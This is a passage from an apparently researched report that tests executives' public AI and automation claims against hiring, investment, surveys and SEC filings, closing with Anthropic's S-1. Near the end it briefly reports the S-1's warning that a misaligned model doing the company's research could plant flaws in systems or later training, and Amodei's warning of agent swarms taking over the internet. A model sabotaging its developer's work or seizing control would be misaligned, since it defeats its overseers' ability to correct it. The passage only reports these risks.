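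In a January 2026 poster of *AI Washing*, Li used the opposite filter, keeping only forward-looking statements about developing AI in-house. Li also limited AI walk to roles that contribute to that development. The sample was again 721 companies and 20,135 firm-quarters, and past talk again did not predict a company's later AI staff. This version tests more directly whether companies carry out the plans they announce.

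Li counted 246 incidents of AI washing among these plans, in which a company talked about future AI work and then hired nobody for it in the next two years. The incidents date from the start of 2016 to mid-2022, because the data ended less than two years after any later statement. The count therefore excludes the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the sample was spread evenly over time, the incidents make up about 1.6% of the firm-quarters up to mid-2022, but a larger share of the quarters in which companies announced any plan.

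Most of the incidents occurred in manufacturing, and smaller companies with less capital were more likely to be responsible. Size may explain some of that pattern without any dishonesty, because a manufacturer with 150 employees can be counted after abandoning one planned hire, while a company with 50,000 employees will almost always hire somebody for AI within two years.

### What investors pay for AI talk

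Li's results on share prices suggest why managers might talk about AI without acting. In the July 2025 paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk, roughly one more AI term per 2,000 words, came with an extra share-price gain of about 0.25% over the three days around an earnings announcement. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $25 million. A higher share of AI staff came with no clear gain over those three days.

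Over longer periods, the ranking reversed, and AI staff predicted larger share gains than talk did. After 360 days, the shares of companies with more talk were about 1.4% ahead, but if a company had no AI staff in the four quarters after it spoke, its shares were about 1.2% behind. Companies one standard deviation higher in AI staff were 25% ahead. Li's poster, which uses the later definitions, gives an initial gain of 0.2% from talk, a fall to −1.9% within a year, and a gain of 9.3% from AI staff over twelve months. Because the estimated gain from AI staff fell by more than half when the definitions changed, forecasters should not rely on its exact size.

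Specialist investors were less easily swayed by talk. Li identified 98 funds that invest in AI companies and found that they were more likely to hold shares in companies with more AI staff. They were also slightly more likely to hold shares in companies that talked about AI, but not if those companies had no AI staff the following year.

Li ranked companies by how much their chief executives stood to gain from a higher share price, measured by how much their personal wealth changes when the price moves by 1%. After ChatGPT's release, companies in the top fifth increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those in the bottom fifth. Their AI staff grew by only 0.04 standard deviations more, a difference that could be due to chance.

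The theory of cheap talk similarly suggests that companies will talk more about AI when they need money. Li tested this with seasoned equity offerings, in which a listed company sells new shares. According to Li's poster, companies talked much more about AI in calls held within a week of an offering but did not increase their AI staff, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as much as at other times. A claim made just before a share sale therefore deserves less weight than the same claim made a year earlier, at least for companies like those in Li's sample.

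*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that also scores companies by the gap between what they say on earnings calls and the AI work they do, reports that shares are overvalued for three quarters after a company overstates its AI efforts. A rise in share price soon after an AI announcement is therefore poor evidence that the announcement was true.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition can lead a company that is falling behind to exaggerate its use of AI to look modern, and a company with a real advantage to keep quiet so that rivals don't copy it. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls the second practice AI hushing and measures both on one scale.

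Each year Ju, an accounting researcher at the University of Kentucky, ranked companies against their peers from 1 to 10 by how much they said in annual reports or earnings calls about AI investments they had already made. Ju also ranked them by their share of AI-skilled employees, then subtracted the staff rank from the talk rank. A company ranked 9 for talk and 4 for staff scores +5, which counts as washing, while one with those ranks reversed scores −5, which counts as hushing.

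Ju measured the competitive pressure on a company by comparing its rivals' research spending over five years with its own, giving more weight to rivals with similar products. A one-standard-deviation rise in pressure moved companies 0.78 ranks towards washing. Companies under pressure increased both their talk and their AI staff, but talk rose more. To test whether the pressure caused the gap, Ju looked at tax credits that cut the cost of research for rivals in other states. Companies whose rivals benefited from the credits also moved towards washing.

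These companies did act, so an outsider who heard one of them announce a larger AI effort would have been right to expect an increase but would have overestimated its size. Ju's scale compares ranks, so it can identify companies that exaggerate more than their peers, but if every company in a group exaggerated equally, all of them would score zero.

### The Chinese results

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, repeated Li's comparison with about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. They also left out software and IT firms. They used financial reports and investor slides instead of earnings calls, and used a model that reads text and images to check whether the charts supported the words. A generic stock picture beside a bold claim raised a company's rhetoric score. They measured real investment by combining patent quality, spending on software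 and data that the company records as an asset, and technical staff's share of pay.

Wen and Guo labelled a firm-quarter as AI washing if the company was in the top 30% of its industry for rhetoric and in the bottom half for investment over the following year. About 12.4% of firm-quarters met both conditions, compared with the 15% (30% of 50%) expected if rhetoric and investment were unrelated. This means that about 59% of the companies in the top 30% for rhetoric were in the top half for investment. Wen and Guo compare their figure with one of 10.8% that they attribute to Li, but Li's July 2025 paper does not contain it.

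Their regressions show the same contrast as Li's. Companies that used more rhetoric later invested more, but within a company, the estimated effect of rhetoric on investment was close to zero in each of the next four quarters. Among the half of companies that found it hardest to raise money, more rhetoric was followed by slightly less investment.

Wen and Guo also found that companies fitting the AI-washing pattern had talked more than others in their industries about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, but had not built businesses around either. A forecaster can easily check how a single company handled these earlier trends, since the old reports are public and the outcome is known.

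### AI talk and total investment

Other researchers compare AI talk with companies' total investment. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that sentences about AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024), Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues compared those calls with the investment that companies reported in their 10-K filings and concluded that spending on capital and research had not risen to match.

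Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, scored every US listed company by the balance of positive and negative words in its sentences about AI. (Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed is not the Li who wrote *AI Washing*.) Almost a quarter of companies counted as AI-positive by the third quarter of 2025, up from nearly none in 2016. In the first three quarters of 2025, these companies' capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster than other companies'. They accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending since the start of 2024.

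The capital spending of AI-positive companies contributed 11 points of growth in 2025, and the largest 1% of companies accounted for 10 of them, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the other AI-positive companies barely raised their spending. The 2024 conclusion still describes them fairly well, although a company that rents computing from Amazon records the cost as an expense, so its AI spending appears in Amazon's capital budget instead of its own.

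For the four giants, optimistic talk and spending went together. But Kalyani and Li measured both at the same time, so their result doesn't show that the talk could have been used to predict the spending. The companies may have sounded optimistic because they had already placed the orders.

Most statements about AI and productivity can't be checked against results when managers make them, because they are about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) classifies productivity statements from about 490,000 earnings calls held between 2000 and 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of the other productivity sentences. The AI sentences were also more likely to describe a rise in productivity (95%, compared with 75% of the others). Because nearly all of them are optimistic, they do little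 to distinguish one company from another.

### Investment plans that came true

A much larger study suggests that managers' statements on earnings calls can be reliable. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, examined 74,429 calls by nearly 3,900 US companies between 2006 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT each transcript in parts and asked how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. The five possible answers ran from "decrease substantially", scored −1, to "increase substantially", scored +1. Parts with no information on capital spending scored zero, and the company's investment score was the average across all parts.

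Companies with higher scores invested more over the next nine quarters. The result held with firm fixed effects, so a company that sounded keener to invest than usual then invested more than usual. It also held after Jha and colleagues controlled for past spending, cash flow and the ratio of stock market value to assets, which economists use to summarize investment opportunities. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was followed by extra spending equal to 0.51% of the company's assets over the nine quarters. A typical company spends about 1.15% of its assets each quarter, so this is an increase of about 5%.

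ChatGPT's scores may partly reflect information about what companies did after the calls, because its training data ran to September 2021, later than every call in the main sample. Jha and colleagues repeated the analysis with calls from late 2021 to the end of 2022, after the training data ended, and the score predicted spending at least as well. They also removed names and dates from a tenth of the original transcripts. The score still predicted spending, but the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than with the names left in. Some of that drop may be because ChatGPT could no longer recognise the companies, but removing product names also makes a transcript harder to understand.

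Share prices in Jha and colleagues' study followed a pattern similar to the one Li found. After a call with a high investment score, the company's shares rose by about 0.6%, then did worse than expected for up to nine quarters, even though the company did invest. Jha and colleagues expected this because, under standard theory, companies that invest heavily earn lower returns later. An early gain followed by a weaker period therefore doesn't prove that a manager was bluffing. Li's comparison between companies that had AI staff after talking and those that did not is stronger evidence on that question.

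### Why plans predict spending and AI talk does not

Both Li and Jha's team compared each company with itself, so statistical method doesn't explain their different results. They studied different kinds of statement. A plan to raise capital spending has a direction and usually an amount, and investors will look for the result in the accounts. Analysts ask about it again three months later. A finance chief who announces an increase and then cuts spending will have to explain why, and may find it harder to raise money next time.

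Company accounts have no standard line for AI investment. A company that promises to put AI at the centre of its business can keep that promise by hiring ten engineers, buying a software subscription or holding a training day, and investors have no agreed way to judge whether it has failed. In terms of the earlier theory, such promises are close to cheap talk, whereas others can soon check a spending plan.

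The two groups of researchers also measured different kinds of company behavior. Managers know much of next year's capital spending when they speak, because large projects take years and they have already signed contracts. Hiring AI specialists is easier to postpone. Companies can also buy AI as a service, so some of the gap that Li found may be real AI investment that never appears in a job description, though it's hard to say how much. Comparing the same AI statements with spending on software and cloud computing could give a different result.

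The contrast suggests that a statement about AI deserves more trust the more it resembles a capital budget, with an amount, a date and a published figure to check it against. Neither study tested this rule. Under it, a forecaster would trust an announcement of data-centre spending, which meets all three conditions, more than a claim like "AI is transforming how we work", which meets none.

### Calls that mention hiring

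Claims about headcount matter most for automation, but there is little research on them. Jha and colleagues built an employment score in the same way as their investment score, by asking ChatGPT how each company planned to change its number of employees. They compared it with a survey that asked finance chiefs how much they expected their domestic full-time staff to change over the next twelve months. The two were positively but weakly correlated, with the score accounting for 0.7% of the variation in the survey answers, half the figure for capital spending.

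The employment score could be useful despite its weak agreement with the survey. The investment score agreed with the survey only a little better, and it still predicted what companies spent. But Jha and colleagues compared the employment score only with finance chiefs' expectations, not with how many people their companies later employed.

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that industries whose companies reported more use of generative AI on earnings calls also mentioned it more often in job postings. This supports the view that calls contain some truth about where AI is in use. However, the study compares industries, so it is closer to Li's comparison of different firms than to the test within a single firm. Job postings that ask for AI skills also don't show whether a company will need fewer people in total.

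None of these researchers compared a company's statements that AI will reduce or hold down its staff with its later headcount. They studied whether companies that promote AI hire people to build it. A company could fail Li's test because it hired no AI specialists and still be right that AI would let it manage with fewer clerks.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Li excluded technology companies because the study concerned firms that invest in AI to improve their own operations, not those that "merely sell AI products". The Chinese sample also lacks technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the years these studies cover, so they held no public earnings calls. Applying Li's result to AI developers' claims about automation is therefore an inference.

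This measure would mean something different at a company that sells AI models, where a growing share of AI staff shows that the business is expanding. If the head of such a company announced that AI would soon do most of its engineering and then hired 500 more AI engineers, they would pass Li's test even though the hiring contradicted the announcement.

Li's evidence on motives probably applies better to AI developers. Investors reward AI talk in industries where AI is a side project, and they have at least as much reason to reward it where AI is the whole business. Companies in Li's sample talked more about AI just before selling shares, and developers need far more outside money than most manufacturers. However, developers' investors may be better at spotting empty claims, since the specialist funds in Li's study did not reward AI talk that wasn't backed by AI staff.

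Jha and colleagues did include software companies, so their finding on investment plans applies more directly to listed developers such as Microsoft and Alphabet. But the investment score was less predictive for large companies than for small ones, and it had no clear predictive power for companies with mature products. Market prices may already reflect most of a large company's plans. A small, fast-growing developer fits the group whose spending plans were most informative, but its statement that it will spend more on computing doesn't indicate how many people it will employ.

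## Surveys of executives' hiring plans and what followed

Executives also tell researchers in confidence how many people they expect to employ. Central banks run some of the most careful of these surveys. They publish only combined results, so investors, employees and competitors never learn what a particular executive answered, which removes most of the motives that distort public statements. Executives can still answer honestly and be wrong, though, and they face no penalty for answering carelessly.

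Jha and colleagues found that the hiring plans described on earnings calls only weakly matched finance chiefs' survey answers, and they didn't compare either with later headcount. Central banks have made that comparison for private survey answers.

### How well ordinary hiring plans come true

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta set up its Survey of Business Uncertainty in 2014, and about 1,000 senior US executives now answer it each month. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel collects about 2,500 answers a month from UK firms. Both banks recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them. Paid online surveys are more likely to include impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in research cited in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

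Each quarter, executives on both panels forecast their firm's employment growth over the next twelve months. Yotzov and colleagues compared those forecasts with the growth each firm reported a year later. In one panel, with 40,717 pairs of forecast and outcome, the slope was 0.47, meaning that firms forecasting growth ten percentage points higher than others grew only 4.7 points faster on average. The slope for sales forecasts was almost the same, at 0.49.

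Yotzov and colleagues call executives' forecasts accurate, and firms that plan more hiring do tend to hire more, but the differences between firms' plans are about twice as large as the differences in their later hiring. Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain this, because the firms planning the most hiring include many whose executives happened to guess too high, and the firms planning the deepest cuts include many whose executives guessed too low. In the US survey, executives who report more uncertainty about their forecasts also make larger errors.

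This record concerns total headcount one year ahead, which executives budget for and largely control. Predicting AI's effect on headcount is harder because executives have to separate it from every other cause, and nobody can check their answers afterwards from payroll figures alone. Yotzov and colleagues treat the panels' forecasting record as a reason to trust executives' answers about AI, but it only partly supports those answers.

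### What executives expect AI to do to their own staff

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions about AI. They used the US and UK panels, the Bundesbank's panel of German firms (the Bundesbank is Germany's central bank) and an Australian panel run by Macquarie University. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They were asked how adopting AI had affected their firm's number of employees over the past three years and how they expected it to over the next three. The five possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%, with "no impact" in the middle.

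More than 90% of the executives surveyed said AI had had no effect on their headcount so far. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the US and the UK, and 81% in Australia. In the study's February version, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported that over 80% of firms saw no effect on employment or productivity. Counting each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, Yotzov and colleagues estimated that the average effect on headcount over the past three years was almost exactly zero.

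Executives expected larger effects on employment over the next three years. While 63% still expected no effect, 18% expected a fall of less than 5% and 8% expected a larger fall. On average, they expected employment to fall by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. UK executives expected a fall of 1.4% and US executives 1.2%.

These changes are much smaller than the public warnings suggest. If entry-level office staff make up more than a tenth of a firm's workforce, an executive who expected to lose half of them, as Amodei predicted for the economy, would have to choose the largest decrease listed in the survey. Only 8% of executives chose it.

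The averages may still understate the cuts some executives plan, because a planned cut of 40% counts the same as one of 7.5%. If the executives who chose the largest decrease expected to cut 20% of their staff on average, the overall expected fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%.

Between February and April 2025, UK executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected a 1.4% reduction. The share of UK firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% over the same period, so the executives may have learned from experience. What they heard about AI may also have influenced them. *Beliefs about Bots*, a 2025 survey experiment with German employers, reports that new information about AI lowered expected employment growth among employers who regularly used generative AI, though they also expected fewer dismissals. Other employers barely changed their plans.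 Confidential survey answers may therefore partly reflect the public claims that a forecaster wants to test them against.

### Expectations and the next year's reports

Nobody can test a three-year forecast made at the end of 2025 until the end of 2028, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) asks about shorter periods. Each August since 2024, it has asked service firms and manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey how AI changed their workforce over the past six months and what changes they expect over the next six.

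In the first wave, the New York Fed's *AI and the Labor Market* (2024) reported that 10% of service firms using AI had already reduced staff because of it, and that about 13% expected layoffs in the following six months. A year later, the bank's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reported that only 1% had laid off workers, but 13% again expected layoffs in the months ahead. The next table compares the 2025 expectations with the results in the bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). All the figures are shares of service firms that use AI or plan to.

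| Change because of AI | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | nearly 50% | just over 33% |

The columns cover different months. Executives surveyed in August 2025 gave their plans through about February 2026, while those surveyed in August 2026 reported what their firms had done since about February. If a firm cut jobs in autumn 2025 as planned, those cuts would not appear in the right-hand column. The New York Fed also compares all the answers from each survey without matching a firm's forecast to its own later report, so some of the gap may come from different firms answering each time.

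The group of AI users also changed. In August 2025, 44% of service firms expected to use AI in the next six months, but 61% reported using it a year later. As a share of all service firms, just under 6% expected AI-related layoffs and about 2.4% later reported them, while about 11% expected to reduce hiring and about 9% reported doing so. On this measure, executives expected layoffs at more than twice the rate later reported, but their expectations of reduced hiring were nearly right.

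Manufacturers also overestimated how much AI would change their hiring and retraining. In August 2025 none expected layoffs, and a year later none reported any. Nearly 10% expected to hire fewer people, but only a handful did. Between 10% and 15% expected to hire more people because of AI, but none did. Nearly half expected to retrain staff, but just over a fifth reported doing so. Fear of AI can't explain these errors, because the executives overestimated new hiring and retraining too.

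They underestimated adoption, however. About a third of manufacturers expected to use AI, but 51% were using it a year later. Perhaps executives assume that firms will reorganise work around AI as soon as they start using it, when reorganising takes longer. Three-quarters of service firms described their investment in AI as minimal to modest in 2026, and at the median AI-using service firm only 17% of workers used it. Ngo and Waddell (2026) noted in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* that many firms in another part of the country were still paying for subscriptions and training to find out how best to use AI.

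Surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond allow a check on whether firms adopted AI as they expected. In June 2024, 45% of firms expected to automate tasks with AI by 2026. Kosakow and Waddell (2026), in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*, compared this with December 2025, when 56% said they used AI in their operations, and concluded that the forecasts had been generally accurate. The two surveys asked different questions of a different mix of firms. The closest later match to the 2024 question is the share using AI to automate repetitive tasks, which was about 40%. Both later figures are roughly in line with the 2024 forecast.

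Their reasons for adopting AI were a poorer guide to staffing. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of Firms Using AI Say Goal Is to Cut Staffing* (2024) reported that, in the June 2024 survey, 45% of the firms that had been using AI since early 2022 were automating tasks to reduce staffing and labour costs. By December 2025, firms named efficiency and productivity much more often than lower labour costs. Kosakow and Waddell found that AI users were no more likely than other firms to report a fall in employment over the past month, which is a short period in which to look for an effect, or to expect a fall over the next six months.

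### Finance chiefs' plans for 2026

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey chief financial officers (CFOs) every quarter. CFOs approve hiring budgets, so their plans should be better informed than most. From November 11 to December 16, 2025, the survey included special questions on AI, which 603 members of the regular panel answered, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The researchers also surveyed members of an association of financial executives.

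Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found little sign in executives' survey answers that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their staff, but smaller ones expected modest gains. Yotzov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the UK, where executives at larger companies expected bigger reductions. For forecasting Amazon or Microsoft, the answers from large companies are more useful than the average.

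Finance chiefs also forecast that routine clerical jobs would fall by two percentage points as a share of staff by 2028, CFO Dive reported, while the share of engineers, data scientists and other technical staff would rise. A company could make this shift by hiring an analyst whenever a clerk left, which would leave its total headcount unchanged.

The hiring plans that finance chiefs gave at about the same time are consistent with this. Over half said their firms were hiring replacements and 40% said they were hiring for new positions, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025). In the next wave, from February 17 to March 5, 2026, most firms were still hiring, again more often to replace people than to fill new posts, and very few expected layoffs. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that about a quarter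 of the firms investing in equipment were doing so at least partly to rely less on labour. Finance chiefs' plans were broadly the same in both waves, but testing whether firms followed them requires employment figures for the end of 2026.

### What the answers leave out

An executive who reports that AI reduced hiring is estimating how many people the firm would have hired without it. The New York Fed asks firms whether they hired fewer people than they would have without AI, but no personnel record contains that number. About 3,000 US employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Executives know more about budgets, but employees may know more about what the tools can do, and neither group can observe what employment would be without AI.

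Some answers are hard to reconcile. UK executives in hotels and restaurants expected AI to reduce their staff by 1.8%, one of the largest falls in any sector. Yet they expected much smaller productivity gains than the 2.8% that executives in information and communications expected. If AI replaced 1.8% of the staff and sales stayed the same, sales per employee would rise by about 1.8%. Some of these executives may have been blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as companies sometimes do when they announce layoffs.

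In January 2026, the Bank of England asked about a sixth of its UK sample how they would achieve any fall in staff they expected from AI. About two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. Counting layoffs would therefore miss most of it, and outsiders can detect reduced hiring only through job postings, headcount or the share of junior staff. The New York Fed found in 2025 that firms had mostly cut back on hiring for jobs that require a college degree, though firms that hired more people because of AI also mostly wanted graduates. In 2026, it found that 15% of firms had hired fewer people and 13% had hired more, but these figures count firms, not jobs, so the overall effect could be a net loss or a net gain.

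The surveys also leave out new companies. Yotzov and colleagues point out that AI could create jobs at firms too young to be in their samples or not yet founded. Executives also don't forecast the jobs that might follow elsewhere if AI lowers prices or raises incomes, so even accurate answers would not be enough to forecast employment across the economy.

Very few respondents run companies that develop AI. Their firms mostly buy it, and in the New York region only about 5% of service firms described their use of AI as a major strategic investment. A developer such as Anthropic gives its engineers the newest models and grows far faster than a typical firm on these panels. In the US survey, executives were less certain of their forecasts when their firm's size had recently changed quickly, and the least certain executives made the largest errors. AI developers' hiring plans are therefore likely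 to be less accurate than those of the average firm, even when executives share them sincerely and in private.

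## What companies tell regulators

Unlike a careless answer to a central bank survey, a careless sentence in an SEC filing can bring a lawsuit or a fine, and a deliberate lie can bring a prosecution. Those penalties make filings more reliable than interviews on some points, but they also push companies to be vague, include many warnings, and leave out plans they don't have to publish.

### Liability for false statements

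In the US, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities, to make an untrue statement of a material fact or to leave out a fact whose absence makes a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The rule covers what executives say in interviews, social media posts and earnings calls, and it also applies to private companies that raise money from venture capital funds. Investors who sue under it must prove, among other things, that the speaker lied or was reckless and that they lost money as a result.

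A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces heavier liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue it over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they checked the document with reasonable care. The SEC does not guarantee the contents. Anthropic says on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

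These rules affect the three kinds of claim differently. A forecast about the economy is usually an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A report on the firm is much riskier because it can be checked. If a company states that AI resolves 60% of its customers' complaints, a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the records and compare. Courts will probably dismiss a statement that AI is "transforming" customer service as puffery, meaning praise too vague for any investor to rely on.

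The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. A forecaster who finds an exact figure for internal automation in a filing should give it more weight than the same figure in an interview, because the company accepted a risk it could easily have avoided. A missing figure is weaker evidence, since lawyers would often advise leaving out even a flattering one.

### Protection for plans

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, which include projections of revenue and capital spending as well as management's plans for future operations. A company can defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. This is why Alphabet's head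 of investor relations read out a warning before the chief executive spoke. The safe harbour doesn't restrict the SEC, and it doesn't cover claims about the present, such as the share of code that AI writes today.

Congress excluded initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC from the act's protection for forecasts. A chief executive of a listed company who says on an earnings call, with the usual warnings, that the company plans to hold its staff at 10,000 next year is protected, but one who puts the same sentence in a first S-1 is not. Courts may still dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with specific warnings, but the second executive takes on more legal risk by publishing the number and gains little. The prospectuses of Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore likely to contain fewer numerical staffing plans than the remarks of Microsoft or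 Alphabet executives, and the absence of such numbers would not show that the companies have no plans.

### Publicity before a share sale

The 1933 act also limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares. The company may not offer the shares to the general public until it files a registration statement. From then until the SEC declares the statement effective, any written offer must be an approved prospectus. The SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer, and buyers can demand their money back if the company breaks these rules.

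Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned share offering in a bare notice. Anthropic (2026) used it on June 1 to say that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It gave the type of share but had not set the number or price, and it made the sale subject to market conditions. The notice contains nothing about the business. A separate rule lets a company keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives customers, but does not cover forward-looking information. When *Playboy* printed an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the text to its prospectus and so accepted liability for it.

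Legal caution is thus another possible reason, alongside salesmanship and new evidence, that AI executives softened their tone on jobs in 2026. But it can't explain everything. In September, between Anthropic's draft and its public filing, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents able to take over the internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). He would probably not have said this publicly if the company's lawyers had silenced him.

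### Cases about false claims of automation

In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Later cases were more directly about automation. Presto Automation told investors that its voice assistant for drive-through restaurants removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work.

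Shareholders have made similar accusations in court. Innodata, which prepares data for AI developers, was sued by its shareholders in 2024 for allegedly passing off the labour of low-paid offshore staff as AI. Apple's shareholders sued in 2025 over its statements about when new AI features for Siri would be ready. That suit concerns a plan, so the plaintiffs have to overcome the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which did not protect Presto's claims about what its product already did.

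The Presto, Nate and Innodata disputes were all about human labour hidden behind a supposedly automatic product. An outsider can look for that labour in contractor spending and overseas job advertisements. None of the disputes concerned an executive's prediction that AI would shrink their own company's staff. Such predictions are usually vague, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that one of them caused the share price to fall.

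The penalties for companies also look small beside the rewards. Presto paid no fine, while Li found that investors reward even a little extra AI talk on earnings calls. Individuals face a larger threat, since Saniger has been criminally charged. The law therefore probably does more to deter executives from claiming automation that doesn't exist than to deter companies from exaggerating what they have.

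### The growth of AI language in filings

The safe harbour gives companies a reason to warn about AI, and rapidly growing numbers have done so. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in their 2020 reports to 43% in their 2024 reports. Mentions in the section describing the company's business grew much less, from 12% to nearly 25%.

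About a quarter of all companies (26%) named AI as a risk without mentioning it in their description of the business, while 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Many of the warnings were generic, and legal and competitive risks were the most common. A company can add such a warning easily, and it helps in a later lawsuit, so a new AI risk factor is weak evidence of whether the company uses AI or expects it to replace anyone.

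A federal appeals court ruled in 2021, in a case against Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. A change from "could" to "has" in a company's risk warnings may therefore reflect a real event that the company's lawyers decided it had to disclose.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examines how much of the new language describes AI that companies are using. It covers 33,064 annual, quarterly and current reports filed between 2017 and 2025 by 653 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in that period. A keyword search found 26,279 usable passages about AI, each made up of a sentence and its neighbours. A passage counted as describing use only if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and stated explicitly that the technology was in use or in place. "We use machine learning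 to route customer requests" qualifies, but a plan to build such a system doesn't.

A small language model sorted the passages, and Karasan corrected its totals using 1,000 passages that a person had reviewed. The correction raised the share of passages that described use from 11.6% to 16.5%, because the model had missed almost half of the passages that did.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
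| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages describing use, per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing use | 25.8% | 13.5% |
| Share describing planned use | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Share that is general or unclear | 66.4% | 80.6% |

Passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, while passages describing current use became 3.3 times as frequent. About 89% of the increase described something other than current use. The share describing current use also fell in 10-Ks alone, from 26.2% to 14.9%, and it fell when Karasan held the mix of industries and filing types constant.

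The growth in AI language overstated the growth in reported AI use by nearly a factor of two, but reported use still tripled. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages describing use stayed at about nine. Passages describing use then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Reports of use therefore rose about a year after general talk did, but this is a single episode across the whole market, and Karasan did not test whether a company's talk predicts its own use.

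Planned use makes up only about 6% of AI passages in regulatory filings, whereas the St. Louis Fed found that nearly all the sentences linking AI to productivity on earnings calls were about future gains. The two measures count different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that companies save talk of their plans for settings where investors can ask about them and the safe harbour is easiest to use.

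Karasan's figures have some weaknesses. They don't measure how many companies use AI, because several passages can describe the same system. An AI-assisted review also changed some of the human labels that he used to correct the model. He measured what companies reported and didn't check whether the systems existed.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. About 30% of the filing's 240,000 words describe risks (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Several of those risks concern topics on which the company's leaders have made their boldest public claims.

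| Subject | Public statements | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI writing code | Engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 | Claude writes "a large and growing share" of the code |
| AI doing AI research | AI that builds its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come soon | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress |
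| Jobs | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years | Job displacement is a possible cost to Anthropic |

The coding figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company published in June. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the corresponding sentence in the S-1, which gives no number. That sentence adds that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and it leads into a warning that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, could introduce flaws into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. The essay presents the same fact as an achievement. A forecaster can trust both documents on the direction of change, but only the essay gives a number, and that number measures code shipped, which is weak evidence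 of how many engineers the company needs.

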